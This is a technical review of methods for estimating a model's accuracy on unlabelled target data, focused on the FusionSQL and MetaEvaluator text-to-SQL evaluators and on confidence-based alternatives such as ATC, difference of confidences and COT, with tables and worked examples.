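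In the FusionSQL experiments, the error also fell as the datasets used for fitting grew. With datasets of 2,000 questions from the team's own varied collection, the MAE was already about 6 points. Evaluators fitted on WikiSQL subsets of the same size did worse, so variety seems to have mattered more than size.

### Number of projections

The computation needed for sliced Wasserstein distance grows in proportion to the number of directions. Pham and colleagues found that the evaluator's error stopped falling beyond about 32 directions. They also replaced some of the random directions with the leading principal components of the combined source and target embeddings, along which the data varies most. They compared several mixtures with a version that used 64 random directions.

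| Principal components + random directions | Time (s) | Memory (GB) | Change in MAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 64 | 3.42 | 8.9 | baseline |
| 4 + 12 | 0.96 | 2.8 | +0.60 |
| 6 + 16 | 1.12 | 3.0 | +0.28 |
| 8 + 16 | 1.27 | 3.2 | +0.19 |
| 10 + 24 | 1.48 | 3.6 | −0.02 |
| 12 + 32 | 1.94 | 4.5 | −0.05 |

The mixture of 10 and 24 takes less than half the time and memory of the baseline with no measurable loss, given the uncertainty of 0.11 to 0.15 on each change. Principal components help with the dilution problem when a shift lies along directions of high variance. A shift along a direction in which both samples vary little can still go undetected, because the components leave that direction out and the random projections barely detect it. The components also change with the target workload, but fixing the random directions in advance removes one source of noise from comparisons between workloads.

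## Learning to predict accuracy from several distances

Each of these distances misses some differences between the source and the target, but they do not all miss the same ones. For example, the Mahalanobis deviation distinguishes a target that is narrower than the source from one that is wider, while the Fréchet distance does not. Supporters of hidden-layer descriptors can therefore argue that several distances together give a usable estimate of accuracy, even if a single distance is too crude.

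A linear model is probably too rigid to predict accuracy from these distances. For a given Fréchet distance, it subtracts the same amount from the predicted accuracy whatever the Mahalanobis deviation is, whereas a neural network can learn to subtract less when the target data has only contracted.

The distances don't record the direction of a shift, so even a perfect network cannot recover it from them. Suppose the source cloud is symmetrical, and one target moves a unit towards nested queries while another moves a unit the opposite way, towards simple lookups. All three distances FusionSQL uses are then the same for both targets, although the model will probably do much better on the lookups. Deng and Zheng avoided this problem by giving their network the dataset's mean vector as well as the Fréchet distance. *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021)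 went further and used a summary of the whole set of image features as the regression input. But a mean vector's length and meaning differ from model to model, while distances have the same format for all models, which is convenient for an evaluator that has to serve many.

### How FusionSQL works

An evaluator needs thousands of workloads with known accuracy, but there are only a handful of public text-to-SQL benchmarks. For FusionSQL (March 2026), Pham and colleagues generated their own data. They took tables from two public collections, filtered them with GPT-5 and combined related ones into 24,625 databases. They used existing generators to write SQL queries for these databases and paired each query with questions in several styles. Some questions include irrelevant details, such as a request for customers who went viral on TikTok, when the database has no such information.

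Each query is written before its question, so every question comes with a reference query as its answer. The team reports that the 3.37 million pairs cost $666, or about 0.02 cents each. That budget covered only about one execution check for every ten pairs, so most reference queries passed only lighter checks such as parsing. If a reference query is wrong, a correct answer from the model is counted as a mistake.

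Pham and colleagues drew 30,000 subsets from this corpus, each with up to 10,000 pairs. For a given text-to-SQL model, the steps are:

1. Fine-tune the model on its own training data, then freeze it.
2. Run it on each subset and record its execution accuracy.
3. Compute the Fréchet, Mahalanobis and sliced Wasserstein descriptors between the training data's embeddings and the subset's.
4. Train a small network to predict the accuracy from the descriptors.
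5. For the real target workload, compute the same descriptors and read off the network's estimate.

The network has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, or roughly 43,000 adjustable parameters. Pham and colleagues also tried simpler regressors, such as nearest neighbours and decision trees. The network had the lowest error and kept improving up to 30,000 subsets. Beyond that, the computation needed for training rose sharply for little gain.

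The choice of subsets matters more than their number. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct got 77.2% of the whole corpus right, with 86.5% on the simplest tier of queries and 59.8% on the hardest. If every subset were a plain random sample of 10,000 pairs, the model's accuracy on it would nearly always be within a percentage point of 77.2%, and the network would have almost nothing to learn. The subsets must therefore differ in their mix of databases, SQL operators or question styles. Pham and colleagues describe them as covering a wide range of all three, but give no exact sampling rule. The subsets also overlap heavily. If they were all full size, each pair would appear in about 89 of them, so 30,000 subsets contain far less variety than 30,000 separate workloads would.

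### FusionSQL's errors

Pham and colleagues tested FusionSQL on five shifts from one benchmark to another, with five text-to-SQL models. The table gives the average error over the models, in percentage points. One comparison method, the confidence threshold (ATC), estimates accuracy as the share of answers whose confidence exceeds a cut-off fitted on labelled source data. The other uses GPT-5 to judge the model's queries one at a time.

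| Transfer | FusionSQL | GPT-5 as judge (ArenaCmp) | Confidence threshold (ATC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SParC → CoSQL | 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| Spider → SynSQL-2.5M | 3.7 | 10.1 | 12.7 |
| Spider → BIRD | 4.2 | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| WikiSQL → Spider | 4.2 | 10.9 | 14.1 |
| WikiSQL → Spider 2.0 | 5.3 | 14.6 | 19.9 |

The first transfer, between SParC and CoSQL, is small because both are collections of multi-turn conversations. The last and largest is from single-table questions to Spider 2.0, which has real business databases and deeply nested queries. FusionSQL's error grows as the transfers get harder, but much more slowly than the other methods' errors.

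*Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) compares its estimates with those obtained by labelling a few test examples. The same comparison can be made here. If a model's true accuracy is 50% and someone checks $n$ randomly chosen answers, the resulting estimate is off by about $40/\sqrt{n}$ points on average. An error of 4.2 points is therefore what one would expect from labelling about 90 questions, 5.3 points from about 57, and the confidence threshold's 15.9 points from about 6. If each question took an expert half an hour, predicting accuracy to within 4.2 points would save 45 hours of labelling. But a company that can afford a few hundred labels would do better to buy them, since labels also work under concept shift.

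Labels from the target workload would have been more useful for estimating accuracy directly than for fine-tuning the evaluator. When Pham and colleagues fine-tuned it with labels for 10% or 25% of the workload, the error on Spider to BIRD rose slightly, from 4.2 to 4.6 points. They attribute this to small labelled samples that contain mostly common kinds of question. But 10% of a 10,000-question workload is 1,000 labels, and counting the correct answers among 1,000 chosen at random would give an average error of at most 1.3 points.

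The comparison also lacks the simplest possible baseline, which is to guess the same average accuracy for every dataset. FusionSQL's correlations of 0.53 to 0.70 with the true accuracy limit how far it could beat such a guess. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true accuracies. A constant guess at their mean has a root-mean-square error of $\sigma$. For any estimator whose correlation with the truth is $r$,

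$$\text{RMSE} \ge \sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2},$$

because that is the error of the best straight line through the estimates. With $r = 0.70$ the limit is $0.71\sigma$, and with $r = 0.53$ it is $0.85\sigma$. On the datasets behind those correlations, then, FusionSQL's root-mean-square error can be at most 15% to 29% lower than the constant guess's. That is a bit unfair to FusionSQL, since nobody would know the right constant in advance. Still, an error of 4 or 5 points is impressive only if the true accuracies vary by much more than that.

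Fu and colleagues did include this baseline, using the average accuracy on datasets that already had labels. It beat all their learned evaluators in 3 of 12 settings. For the language model OPT-6.7B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, the average was off by 3.48 points and the best learned evaluator by 3.76. For the same model on a more varied collection of multiple-choice datasets, the average was off by 10.66 points and the evaluator by 2.60. How impressive an MAE below 4 points is therefore depends on how varied the datasets are.

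Pham and colleagues do not report how much FusionSQL's error rises when one of the three descriptors is left out, which is another gap in the evidence that several numbers predict accuracy better than one. The best evidence for this is still Deng and Zheng's comparison of a neural network with a straight line.

### Moving the evaluator to a new model

An evaluator fitted to one text-to-SQL model may be wrong for another, because the second model's embeddings may be more spread out or its accuracy may fall faster with distance. A company comparing ten candidate models would not want to train ten evaluators from scratch.

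Pham and colleagues' first solution, in the FusionSQL paper, was a meta-learning method called Reptile. Meta-learning means training on many related tasks so that a new task needs little further training. Here each task is to predict the accuracy of one text-to-SQL model. Starting from shared weights $\theta$, Reptile takes a few training steps on one model's data to reach $\theta_m$, then moves the shared weights part of the way there:

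$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\theta_m - \theta).$$

After many rounds over many models, $\theta$ is a starting point that needs only a few more steps for the next model. With 20 models used for training and 5 held out, the errors averaged 5.0 to 7.0 points, depending on the transfer. The best GPT-5 judge was off by 9.5 to 11.9 points.

The five held-out models were not very new, because each had a close relative in the training pool. They were CodeLlama-34B, StarCoder2-15B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. The pool had smaller versions of CodeLlama and StarCoder2, larger versions of DeepSeek-Coder and Phi-3, and Mixtral-8x7B, which is from the same developer as Mistral-7B.

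### MetaEvaluator's context vector

The same five researchers developed a second solution, MetaEvaluator, for the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026. Instead of adjusting all the evaluator's weights for each new model, Pham and colleagues adjust only a small extra input, called a context vector, that describes the model:

$$\widehat{M} = g_\theta(\Delta, c_m).$$

The weights $\theta$ are the same for every model, and $c_m$ is specific to model $m$. In a simplified example, suppose we learn from older models that every model loses 10 points of accuracy per unit of distance, but that models start from different levels, so $\widehat{M} = c_m - 10\Delta$. For a new model, we then only need to estimate $c_m$. If the new model gets 71% on a labelled workload at distance 1 and 59% on another at distance 2, the best-fitting $c_m$ is 80, so the estimate for an unlabelled workload at distance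 1.5 is 65%.

In MetaEvaluator, $c_m$ has 512 numbers and the straight line is a network of the same size as FusionSQL's. Training uses a pool of reference models and alternates between two updates:

$$c_m \leftarrow c_m - \alpha\,\nabla_{c_m} L_{\text{train}}(m), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}.$$

The first update adjusts each reference model's context to reduce the error on one set of labelled workloads, with the weights fixed. The second adjusts the weights to reduce the error on another set, with the contexts fixed. For a new model, the company starts with a fresh context vector, runs the model on labelled workloads from the first set, and applies only the first update. Three steps were enough in the experiments.

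If the context is an input alongside the distances, as Pham and colleagues describe, it adds a constant to each of the 256 units in the first layer. This changes where each unit switches on, and therefore which parts of the shared network respond to a given distance. The context can select among the relationships that the weights can already express, but it cannot change the weights. If a new model's accuracy depends on distance in a way that no reference model's did, three steps on the context may not capture it.

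The MetaEvaluator paper omits earlier work on this idea. *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2018) split a network into shared weights and a small context, and adapted only the context to each task. It compared this method with MAML, the best-known meta-learning method, which adapts every weight. On a test of fitting sine curves from a few points, the squared error was 0.84 with one context number, 0.21 with two and 0.19 with anything from four to fifty, against 0.33 for plain MAML. So a couple of numbers can be enough when tasks differ in only a couple of ways. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced MAML, had also tried a context vector and found it "sub-par on more difficult problems".

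The training also differs in a way that might matter. Zintgraf and colleagues reset the context to zero for every task and train the shared weights so that one step from zero works well. MetaEvaluator's published algorithm doesn't reset the context, so a reference model's context can improve over as many as 100 rounds. The training therefore doesn't directly prepare the weights for a context that has been updated for only three steps. MetaEvaluator evidently worked in Pham and colleagues' tests, but a comparison with the earlier method would have been informative.

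### MetaEvaluator's results

Pham and colleagues tested MetaEvaluator on five text-to-SQL models and five image classifiers, all held out and all with hidden layers they could read. The errors below are in percentage points, averaged over the five models in each group.

| Method | Text-to-SQL | Images |
|---|---|---|
| MetaEvaluator | 3.66 | 3.76 |
| Average of most similar labelled datasets | 9.74 | 9.74 |
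| Average of $k$ nearest labelled datasets | 10.18 | 10.18 |
| AutoEval (Deng and Zheng's method) | 12.02 | 11.80 |
| Confidence threshold (ATC) | 17.72 | 17.49 |

The second and third rows are the most informative comparison, because these methods use the same descriptors as MetaEvaluator and the new model's accuracy on labelled datasets. Both average the model's accuracy on the datasets whose descriptors most resemble the target's, but they measure resemblance differently. Pham and colleagues conclude from the gap that MetaEvaluator has learned a transferable relationship, while the simpler methods only look up similar datasets.

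The gap is still surprisingly large. If similar descriptors went with similar accuracies, and the labelled datasets were dense around the target, averaging neighbours would work nearly as well as a network. It did for Fu and colleagues, whose nearest-neighbour evaluator had an average error of 5.94 points, compared with 5.88 for their best method. The real benchmarks may lie outside the range of the labelled datasets, where a network can extrapolate but an average of neighbours must stay within the range of their accuracies. If so, MetaEvaluator's advantage depends on extrapolating correctly, which is hard to guarantee for a new workload.

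It is also odd that, in both of these rows, the averages for text-to-SQL and images match to two decimals, because the tasks and models are unrelated and the results for individual models differ. This may be a coincidence, but someone should rerun the experiment.

A separate test kept the network, descriptors and data fixed and changed only the meta-learning method:

| Method | What adapts to a new model | Error (points) | Steps |
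|---|---|---|---|
| MetaEvaluator | Context vector | 3.26 | 3 |
| Meta-SGD | All weights, with learned step sizes | 8.21 | 9 |
| ANIL | Last part of the network | 8.47 | 8 |
| First-order MAML | All weights | 8.88 | 10 |
| Reptile | All weights | 9.12 | 9 |
| MAML | All weights | 11.63 | 12 |
| ProtoNet | Nothing (compares with stored averages) | 12.45 | 0 |

Pham and colleagues argue that when all the weights adapt, what the evaluator learns from one model interferes with what it learns from another. That explanation is plausible, but most of the alternative methods look suspiciously weak. Full MAML did worse than averaging a few similar datasets did in the previous table. Reptile's error was 9.12 points here, while the same team's Reptile version of FusionSQL had an average error of about 6.2 points over its five transfers. The models and tasks differed, so both figures can be right. Adapting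 only the context probably does help, but by less than the table suggests.

### Labels in a "label-free" method

Both methods need no labels only for the target workload. MetaEvaluator needs labelled workloads twice, first to train on the reference models and again to adapt to each new model. Pham and colleagues warn that adaptation must use the same labelled data as the original training, so the company can't use its own, because the context would otherwise drift away from the values the network can interpret.

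This dependence is common in the field. *Toward Auto-evaluation with Confidence-based Category Relation-aware Regression* (2023) describes the dominant approach as applying different transformations to a labelled validation set and training a regression model on the results, as Deng and Zheng did.

The labels are cheap, but running a new model on the labelled workloads may take a long time. Pham and colleagues put the total time per new model at one to two minutes, including 0.3 minutes (18 seconds) for inference. Each labelled workload has 10,000 examples, so to finish even one text-to-SQL workload in that time, a model would have to write more than 550 queries a second on a workstation with four consumer graphics cards. One of the models tested has 70 billion parameters, and the quoted time can hardly include running such a model on the labelled workloads. A company should therefore expect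 the process to take much longer.

Synthetic labels can also bias the estimates. MetaEvaluator's image training data consists of 2.5 million edited pictures. A diffusion model changes the lighting, materials, camera, background or context, and then CLIP, a network that matches images with text, checks that each picture still fits its label. The check is necessary because an edit can turn a cat into something else, but it also tends to discard pictures in which the cat is still there and hard to recognise. Other classifiers are likely to get those pictures wrong too, so their accuracy on the remaining ones may be higher than on equally unusual real photographs. An evaluator trained on the remaining pictures would then overestimate accuracy under large shifts.

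### Unfamiliar models and unfamiliar shifts

Pham and colleagues tested how much MetaEvaluator depends on having seen similar models and data before. They define model coverage as the share of test architectures that also occur in the reference pool, and they separately reduced the coverage of the training data. The last column shows the errors converted into labelled questions with the same formula as before.

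| Condition | Error (points) | Worth in labelled questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model coverage of at least 75% | 3.06 | 170 |
| Model coverage below 25% | 7.47 | 29 |
| Data coverage of at most 50% | 5.23 | 58 |
| Data coverage of at most 25% | 6.84 | 34 |

They call this graceful degradation, and rightly point out that the errors stay below those of the next-best methods. But when the models are mostly unfamiliar, the estimate goes from being as useful as 170 labels to being as useful as about 30, so a company could do about as well by checking 30 answers.

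The error for a truly new architecture is probably higher than 7.47 points, since that average may include some architectures from the pool. Suppose that familiar architectures have one typical error and unfamiliar ones another. If the two conditions had coverage of exactly 75% and 25%, the figures would imply an error of about 9.7 points for unfamiliar architectures, which is no better than averaging similar labelled datasets. If coverage was 100% and 0%, the error would be 7.47 points. The true error is presumably between the two. Pham and colleagues do not report the error when the model and the shift are both unfamiliar, as they would be for a company that adopts a new architecture for an unusual database.

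Unfamiliar shifts are harder to judge, because the test benchmarks influenced the training data. Pham and colleagues wrote many of their queries with OmniSQL, the generator behind SynSQL-2.5M. They modelled their distracting phrases on BIRD, and took inspiration from SParC and CoSQL for MetaEvaluator's conversational questions. The FusionSQL tests use all four datasets as benchmarks. It is sensible to imitate known kinds of data, but nobody designed the training data with a particular company's database in mind.

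To control costs, Pham and colleagues generated at most 160 candidate queries per database, so a training subset of 10,000 pairs must cover at least 63 databases, while the company's target workload covers one. Questions about one database tend to have similar embeddings, so the evaluator may have to extrapolate even if the questions are ordinary.

Some extrapolation works. Deng and Zheng altered their real test images in ways that were absent from training, including cutting out patches, shearing and changing the colour temperature. Their network had a lower error than the straight line on all nine altered datasets, though these alterations, like those in training, were edits to photographs. Deng and Zheng suggest using out-of-distribution detection to reject targets that resemble nothing in training. A simple version could give no estimate when the descriptor lies outside the range of the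 training descriptors. This would not catch every unfamiliar shift, because two very different shifts can have the same three distances.

### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have published a replication or a detailed criticism of FusionSQL or MetaEvaluator by December 2026, so the evidence for their low errors comes from one team. The code for both is public, so a replication should be feasible.

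The closest independent evidence is Fu and colleagues' study, which also trained small regression models to predict a language model's accuracy on unseen datasets. They used 91 existing datasets instead of synthetic ones, tested four language models of up to 13 billion parameters, and repeatedly held out a fifth of the datasets for testing. On average, their estimates were about as accurate as those obtained by scoring the model on 40 labelled examples. This supports the idea that an evaluator trained on some datasets can work on others. It also suggests that FusionSQL's errors are low, but consistent with what others have achieved.

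Their results for hidden layers are less favourable. They tried three inputs to the evaluator: the distribution of the model's confidence scores over the dataset, the average last-layer embedding (compressed with PCA), and both together. The average errors were 6.27 points with confidence, 8.34 with embeddings and 7.36 with both, so adding embeddings to confidence made the estimates worse. With only tens of datasets to learn from, extra inputs may add more noise than information. This result doesn't rule out FusionSQL's approach, because FusionSQL uses a set of distances rather than an average embedding and has far more training data.

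FusionSQL's large advantage over the confidence threshold may be due partly to its training on labelled data. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the threshold method was also poor, with errors of 20 to 38 points. Regression models trained on the same kind of confidence scores had errors of 2.5 to 11 points, depending on the setting, and most of that improvement came from learning on labelled datasets. FusionSQL had the same benefit, from millions of labelled pairs, while the threshold method it was compared with did not. A fair test would train the same network on the same 30,000 subsets, with confidence scores in place of distances. Pham and colleagues cite Fu and colleagues' paper in the FusionSQL study, but neither of their own papers includes that comparison.

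## Estimating accuracy from the model's own outputs

Fu and colleagues' evaluators did better with confidence scores than with embeddings. This may be because an embedding can change in many ways that don't affect the model's outputs. A classifier's last layer multiplies the embedding by a table of weights, with one row per class, to get the logits. Suppose the embedding has 512 numbers and there are ten classes. Adding the same amount to all ten logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the nine independent differences between logits. The embedding can therefore move in 503 of 512 independent directions without changing the probabilities or the predicted class.

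The Fréchet distance measures movement in all 512 dimensions. If photographs from a new camera differ from the training photographs mostly in the 503 dimensions that don't affect the model's outputs, the distance rises but accuracy stays the same. Movement in those dimensions doesn't change a measure that uses only the outputs.

The argument is weaker for a text-to-SQL model. At each step, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has far more tokens to choose from than the 8,192 numbers in its embedding, so almost any movement in the last layer changes some probability. But most of these changes are too small to alter the query.

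### Detecting a shift from predicted labels

The simplest output is the predicted label. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays in August. For months it predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, the same share as in its training data. In January it predicts pneumonia in 5%, and since the classifier is the same, the X-rays must have changed.

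If the change is a label shift, the predicted labels are enough to work out how common the disease has become. Under label shift, the classifier treats sick patients and healthy patients just as it did before, so

$$q(\hat{y}) = \sum_y p(\hat{y} \mid y)\, q(y),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label. The left side comes from counting predictions in January, and $p(\hat{y} \mid y)$ comes from labelled source data. Suppose the classifier detects 80% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.02% of healthy patients. If $\pi$ is the share of patients with pneumonia in January, then $0.05 = 0.8\pi + 0.0002(1-\pi)$, which gives 6.2%. The same error rates imply that accuracy has fallen from 99.96% to 98.7%. With more classes the method solves one such equation per class, and it fails if the classifier cannot tell some of the classes apart, because the equations then have no unique solution.

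Lipton and colleagues also use predicted labels to test for a shift. They prove that, under label shift and with a unique solution, the distribution of predicted labels stays the same if and only if the distribution of true labels does. A two-sample test can therefore compare one column of predicted labels instead of thousands of pixels. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they removed half of the fives from the source data. Their test detected the difference more reliably than a leading kernel test on the images, and it became more sensitive as they trained the classifier longer.

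Outside label shift, a change in the proportions of predicted labels still proves that the inputs have changed, but the inputs can also change, and accuracy can fall, while those proportions stay the same. Suppose blur makes a classifier label half of the cats as dogs and half of the dogs as cats. If the two animals are equally common, the predictions stay at 50% each while accuracy falls to 50%.

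### Difference of confidences

Softmax probabilities contain more information than labels do, and the average confidence is the simplest way to use them. A model that is overconfident on its source data will probably be overconfident on the target workload too, so Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use only the change in confidence:

$$\widehat{M}_{\text{DoC}} = A_S - (C_S - C_T).$$

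$A_S$ is the accuracy on labelled source data that the model did not train on (the validation data), and $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the average confidences on source and target. Suppose a model has a validation accuracy of 90%, and its average confidence is 92% on the source and 80% on the target. Confidence has dropped by 12 points, so the estimated accuracy is 78%. Using the average target confidence alone would give 80%, because it doesn't correct for the model's 2 points of overconfidence on the source.

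This is the one-number descriptor from the earlier straight-line example, with the slope fixed at 1. Guillory and colleagues also tried fitting the line to labelled datasets. For a given model, $A_S$ and $C_S$ are constants, so the unfitted version ranks datasets in the same order as average confidence. It can improve on average confidence only by reducing the error in percentage points.

The formula assumes that the model is overconfident by the same amount on both datasets. If the true accuracy on the target is 60%, the model is overconfident there by 20 points instead of 2, and the estimate is 18 points too high.

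### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count confident answers instead of averaging their confidence. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), is the confidence threshold that Pham and colleagues compared with FusionSQL. It has two steps:

$$\text{choose } t \text{ so that } \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S} \mathbb{1}[s_i > t] = A_S, \qquad \widehat{M}_{\text{ATC}} = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j=1}^{n_T} \mathbb{1}[s_j > t].$$

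Here $s$ is the confidence in one answer, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, the model gets 90% of the validation data right, so $t$ is the value that 90% of the validation confidences exceed. Say this is 0.70. Now take a target workload with ten inputs and these confidences:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.86, 0.78, 0.66, 0.52, 0.38

Seven of the ten confidences exceed 0.70, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 70%. The average of all ten is 0.80, so the difference of confidences still gives 78%. ATC can also give the higher estimate. If all ten confidences were 0.75, ATC would estimate 100% and the difference of confidences would give 73%.

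ATC's accuracy estimate is exact when the number of correct answers below the threshold equals the number of wrong answers above it.

The score $s$ can also be the negative entropy, $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest. A prediction with two probabilities of 0.5 scores higher than one with a probability of 0.5 and ten of 0.05, although the largest probability is the same.

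Garg and colleagues give a simplified setting in which ATC is exactly right. A classifier relies on one feature that always indicates the correct label and on a second, misleading one that usually agrees with it. When the two agree, the classifier is always right and its confidence is above the threshold. When they disagree, it is sometimes wrong, and the share of these inputs below the threshold equals the share it gets wrong. If the target contains more disagreements, the number of errors and the number of low scores rise in proportion, so the estimate stays correct. But if the reliable feature also becomes weaker in the target, ATC can overestimate accuracy. (Garg and colleagues also prove that no method works for every kind of shift.)

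### Outputs compared with distances

Guillory and colleagues compared measures based on a model's outputs with distances computed from its hidden layers. For 12 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they used the penultimate layer to compute the Fréchet distance, MMD and the separability of source and target. For each measure, they fitted a straight line that predicted the loss of accuracy on artificially corrupted images. They then tested the lines on other kinds of corruption and on six datasets with natural shifts, including newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.

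| Method | Error on natural shifts (points) | Error on new synthetic shifts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no loss of accuracy | 23 | 33 |
| Classifier that separates source from target | about 23 | under 7.6 |
| Fréchet distance | over 9.2 | 3.9 |
| Average confidence, no fitting | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Difference of confidences, fitted line | 5.0 | 3.9 |

On synthetic shifts, the Fréchet distance estimated accuracy as well as the difference of confidences did. On natural shifts, no distance beat the plain average confidence, which needs no labelled datasets. MMD came closest, with an error of 10 points. The difference of confidences had an error of 7.2 points even without a fitted line.

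This is strong evidence against fitting a line to one distance on corrupted images and using that line on natural shifts, but weaker evidence against distances in general. Guillory and colleagues suggest two explanations. The distances may mainly reflect synthetic changes, or fitting on synthetic data may give the wrong relationship for natural shifts. They also tested each distance separately, whereas FusionSQL combines several.

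Fitting on synthetic data also caused problems for methods that use the model's outputs. The difference of confidences had a much smaller advantage over average confidence for networks trained on artificially altered images, and for one of them it did no better. This is probably because such networks handle corruptions unusually well, so the relationship between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images is a poor guide to other shifts. An evaluator for a text-to-SQL model could have the same problem if the model was trained on synthetic questions like those used to fit the evaluator.

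A year later, Garg and colleagues compared ATC with other output-based methods that need no labelled target datasets. One of these trains two copies of the model from different random starting points and estimates accuracy as the share of inputs on which they agree. The errors below are in percentage points, and ATC uses negative entropy.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement of two models | ATC |
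|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, synthetic | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews, natural | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, chosen to make the probabilities fit the source labels. This first step alone cut the error of average confidence on natural ImageNet shifts from 18.1 to 6.0 points.

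The last two rows come from tests in which the classes stay the same but their members change. For example, the dogs in training might include golden retrievers but no huskies, while the target has huskies. All the methods did badly on these tests. On new subgroups of Living-17, the difference of confidences had an error of 24.4 points, which fell to 13.3 after fitting a line on shifts with familiar subgroups, but ATC had an error of 10.2 without any fitting. A new database is more like a new subgroup than a blurred photograph, so these rows may be more relevant to the company.

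### Overconfidence under shift

The main objection to using outputs is that a model can be confident and wrong, particularly on data unlike its training data. One reason is that the last layer can give higher confidence to an embedding just because it is farther from the origin. Earlier, logits of 2, 1 and 0 gave a confidence of 0.67. If the embedding moves twice as far from the origin in the same direction, and the last layer has no constant terms, the logits double to 4, 2 and 0 and the confidence rises to 0.87. Moving farther still would bring the confidence close to 1. The new embedding may be farther from anything in training, which a distance would flag, but the softmax probabilities make the input look easy to classify.

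The errors can be very large. ImageNet-A is a set of natural photographs selected because a classifier mislabeled them. Guillory and colleagues found that average confidence was off by 47.6 points on this set, and the difference of confidences by 38.9. Fitting on natural shifts instead of synthetic ones reduced the second error to 29.3 points, which is still too large for the estimate to be useful in deciding whether to release a model. ImageNet-A is an extreme case, but Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, found similar failures on ordinary subgroup shifts. On some versions of Nonliving-26, ATC predicted an error rate of about 10% when nearly all the answers were wrong.

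Researchers who favor estimating accuracy from a model's outputs have three main replies to critics. They can check whether the predictions are spread plausibly across the classes, replace softmax with a function that exaggerates confidence less, or use distances to identify untrustworthy scores.

### Comparing predictions with the expected mix of labels

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a model assigns each of four blurred photographs a 0.9 probability of showing a cat. Its average confidence is 90%, but if two of the animals are dogs, as we would expect, its accuracy is only 50%. Each probability looks reasonable on its own, and the problem is visible only across the whole set of predictions.

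Lu and colleagues' method, confidence optimal transport (COT), uses this. Write $p_i$ for the probabilities that the model gives to input $i$, and $e_i$ for a label written as a list with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere. COT takes $n$ labels in the same proportions as in the source data and pairs each with one prediction, at the lowest total cost:

$$\widehat{M}_{\text{COT}} = 1 - \min_{\text{pairings } \sigma} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert p_i - e_{\sigma(i)} \rVert_\infty.$$

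The distance between the prediction and the label in a pair is the largest gap between their two lists in any class. In the example, two predictions are paired with the label "cat" at a distance of 0.1 each, and the other two must be paired with "dog" at a distance of 0.9 each. The average distance is 0.5, so the estimated accuracy is 50%.

Average confidence is the special case of COT in which each prediction can be matched to its most probable label. Lu and colleagues use this to prove that COT's estimate of accuracy is never higher than average confidence. Their thresholded version, COTT, counts the pairs whose transport cost exceeds a value set on source data. On new subgroups of Nonliving-26, the error in estimated accuracy was 31.4 points for average confidence, 17.8 for COT, 16.6 for ATC and 10.5 for COTT.

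COT assumes that the target has the same mix of labels as the source. If the new photographs really do contain more cats, COT treats the extra cat predictions as errors. On a collection of online comments where the mix of labels does change, COTT was off by 4.7 points and the difference of confidences by 1.0. COT would therefore be a poor choice for the pneumonia classifier in January, when the rise in positive predictions mostly reflects a real rise in pneumonia.

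### Nuclear norm of the prediction matrix

Another way to combine confidence and spread is to treat the table of softmax probabilities for all $n$ inputs and $k$ classes as a matrix $P$. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) proposed scoring this matrix by its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values $\sigma_r$:

$$\frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}} = \frac{\sum_r \sigma_r(P)}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}.$$

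The singular values measure how much of the matrix lies along each of several independent directions. If every row is the same, there is only one direction and one nonzero singular value. If the rows are confident and point to different classes, there are many. The denominator is the largest value that the sum can take, so the score is at most 1. Four predictions over two classes are enough to show how it behaves:

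| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear norm score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, two for each class | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Certain, all for the same class | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 for each class, every time | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Unlike average confidence, the nuclear norm can distinguish the first two cases. The score is not a percentage, so converting it to an accuracy estimate requires an evaluator fitted to labelled datasets.

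Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm helps most where confidence predicts accuracy poorly. For ConvNeXt, an image classifier, the difference of confidences had an $R^2$ of only 0.54 with accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, while the nuclear norm had 0.97. Across all the networks in their comparison of 12 output scores, the average $R^2$ was 0.87 for the difference of confidences and 0.98 for the nuclear norm.

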